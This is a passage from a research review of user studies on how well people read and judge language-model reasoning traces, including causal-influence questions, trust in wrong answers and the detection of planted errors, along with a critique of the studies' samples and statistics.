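Levy and colleagues asked readers which of four earlier sentences in a reasoning trace had influenced a target sentence. To find the right answers, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose the most probable token, so only the deletion could change the result. If another language model judged the new sentence very different in meaning, the deleted sentence counted as an influence. Only one of the four choices was an influence. Readers saw the trace up to the target sentence and, as a hint,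 how that sentence would begin if the influencing sentence were deleted.

The readers averaged 29% on the 50 questions, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader got 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a science background or familiarity with reasoning traces. On half of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

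In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead starts to write about what it should find first.

A reader who picks the restatement has understood the arithmetic. Deleting that sentence has no effect because the question still gives the 60 metres. Deleting "let me break this down" changes what the model writes next, but the model may well mention the 60 metres a sentence later and reach the same total. The test therefore measures whether readers can predict the model's next sentence, which is much narrower than whether they understand how it got its answer. Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method, which looks at final answers, would be a better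 way to test that understanding.

Even so, the result calls for caution in reading a trace as a chain of reasons. Announcements like "let me break this down" look like padding, so readers probably skip them when looking for causes.

Readers got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues suggest that one model's traces may seem easier to interpret, but there were only 50 questions, so the difference could come from which ones were used.

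### Accepting wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the most direct test of whether traces help people make decisions. Palod and colleagues gave 125 high school graduates problems from an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges, chosen to be too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Each group of 25 saw different material alongside the answers.

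| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation arguing that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted the same share of wrong answers as people who saw no trace, and a larger share of correct ones. Among accepted answers, 41.9% were wrong with a trace, compared with 47.3% without one. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

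The arguments for and against were the most effective at stopping people from accepting wrong answers, but each percentage in the two middle columns comes from only about 100 judgments. Two such figures can differ by 10 points by chance fairly often, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance. The larger rise in accepted correct answers among people who saw a trace is a little less likely to be.

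Summaries matter because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly show users summaries instead of raw traces. In this study, people who read summaries accepted fewer correct answers, and slightly fewer wrong ones, than people who read raw traces. Neither difference is large enough to show whether summaries or raw traces are better for the user.

Readers also rated whether the material helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the raw trace 56.5% of the time, although a different model wrote the explanation afterwards. Readers accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided explanation.

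When readers found a raw trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. One possible reason is that messy traces more often lead to wrong answers. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that wrong traces were longer and still had backtracking near the end. If messy traces do lead to wrong answers more often, a confusing trace is a useful warning that a tidy summary might remove.

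The readers probably didn't study the traces closely. Palod and colleagues expected the session to take about 20 minutes, which leaves two and a half minutes per problem, or time to read perhaps 600 words. DeepSeek-R1's traces average more than that even on grade-school problems. The study therefore shows what happens when people skim a trace, which is probably how most users read one.

### Finding a planted error

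Two other studies put an error into the reasoning and asked people to find it. Neither used raw traces from a reasoning model, so they are better evidence about readers than about traces.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people in university classes. GPT-5 wrote solutions in six formats, averaging about four steps, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them. The most popular format, chosen by 26% of participants, set out a plan before carrying it out. Participants found the faulty step in only 57.1% of flawed solutions in that format, compared with 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which 22% preferred.

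Lim and colleagues also report that readers mistakenly saw errors in 19.2% of correct solutions in the plan format, compared with 7.7% for step-by-step reasoning. Each format received at most 50 judgments, only some of them on correct solutions, so these percentages probably represent about five readers and two readers. The difference in finding real errors is much larger and more convincing.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested 800 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker read one GPT-4V judgment about whether the behaviour in a picture and its description was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they would trust the system to make similar ones.

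| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers are much worse at noticing what a text leaves out than at noticing something false in it. This matters for traces with joined steps, like those in Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter task, where a reader would have to notice that a line is missing. It also matters for summaries, which leave out most of the trace by design.

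Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, without changing agreement or trust. If 66% of readers would report an error when the wording is neutral, about 54% would when it is confident. DeepSeek-R1's expressions of confidence could similarly discourage readers from checking at points where the model itself goes on to check.

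Park and colleagues stress that people keep trusting flawed reasoning, because trust is correlated with agreement (0.82) and both fall as error reports rise. As one would hope, people who noticed an error trusted the system less, and average trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. The problem is that a third of readers missed these errors and 60% missed an omission.

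### Who the readers were

| Study | Readers | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Bhambri and colleagues | 100 people on Prolific, most with a degree | Raw traces, summaries, explanations or verified steps |
| Felder and colleagues | 18 people at a university, 11 of them in computing or engineering | Raw traces in three layouts |
| Levy and colleagues | 80 native English speakers with degrees, on Prolific | Raw traces, one sentence at a time |
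| Palod and colleagues | 125 high school graduates on Prolific | Answers alone or with one of four kinds of text |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 people from university classes | Short solutions in six formats |
| Park and colleagues | 800 Mechanical Turk workers | Short moral arguments |

None of these studies set out to recruit experts in the subject of the traces, or people who regularly read traces for work. Experts might do much better with difficult material. Bernick thought a chemist could read all of a trace that GPT-4o had scored as partly illegible, but a crowd worker almost certainly couldn't.

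Experts might also benefit less. In Palod and colleagues' study, readers who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no reasoning and 58.9% with a raw trace. For readers who said they knew the answer, the figures were 80.0% with no reasoning, 63.6% with a raw trace and 79.2% with a summary. Few readers said they knew the answer, so the drop with a raw trace may be chance, but a long and doubtful trace could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct judgment. An experiment on teachers marking solutions in their own subject would test this properly.

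### The missing human control

None of the six studies includes reasoning written or spoken by a person. The closest substitute is the verified steps in Bhambri and colleagues' study, which a program wrote. It is therefore unclear how much of the readers' trouble comes from the traces being machine-written and how much comes from their being unedited. A person's private notes, with their idiosyncratic references, might well score below 3.4 for readability.

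Studies of readability and error detection could fairly easily add a control, because Li, Kargupta and colleagues already have think-aloud transcripts and model traces for the same 30 problems. Researchers could show readers either a person's transcript or a model's trace, without saying which it was, and ask whether the answer is right. Mistakes damage the coherence of people's transcripts much more than that of model traces, so readers should spot a person's mistakes more easily. The researchers would also need solutions that people had typed, because the hesitations of speech would reveal which transcripts came from people.

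Levy and colleagues' test is harder to repeat with people, because nobody can delete a sentence from someone's memory and have them continue without it. An approximate version would stop people partway through writing a solution, remove one line, and see how other people continue it.
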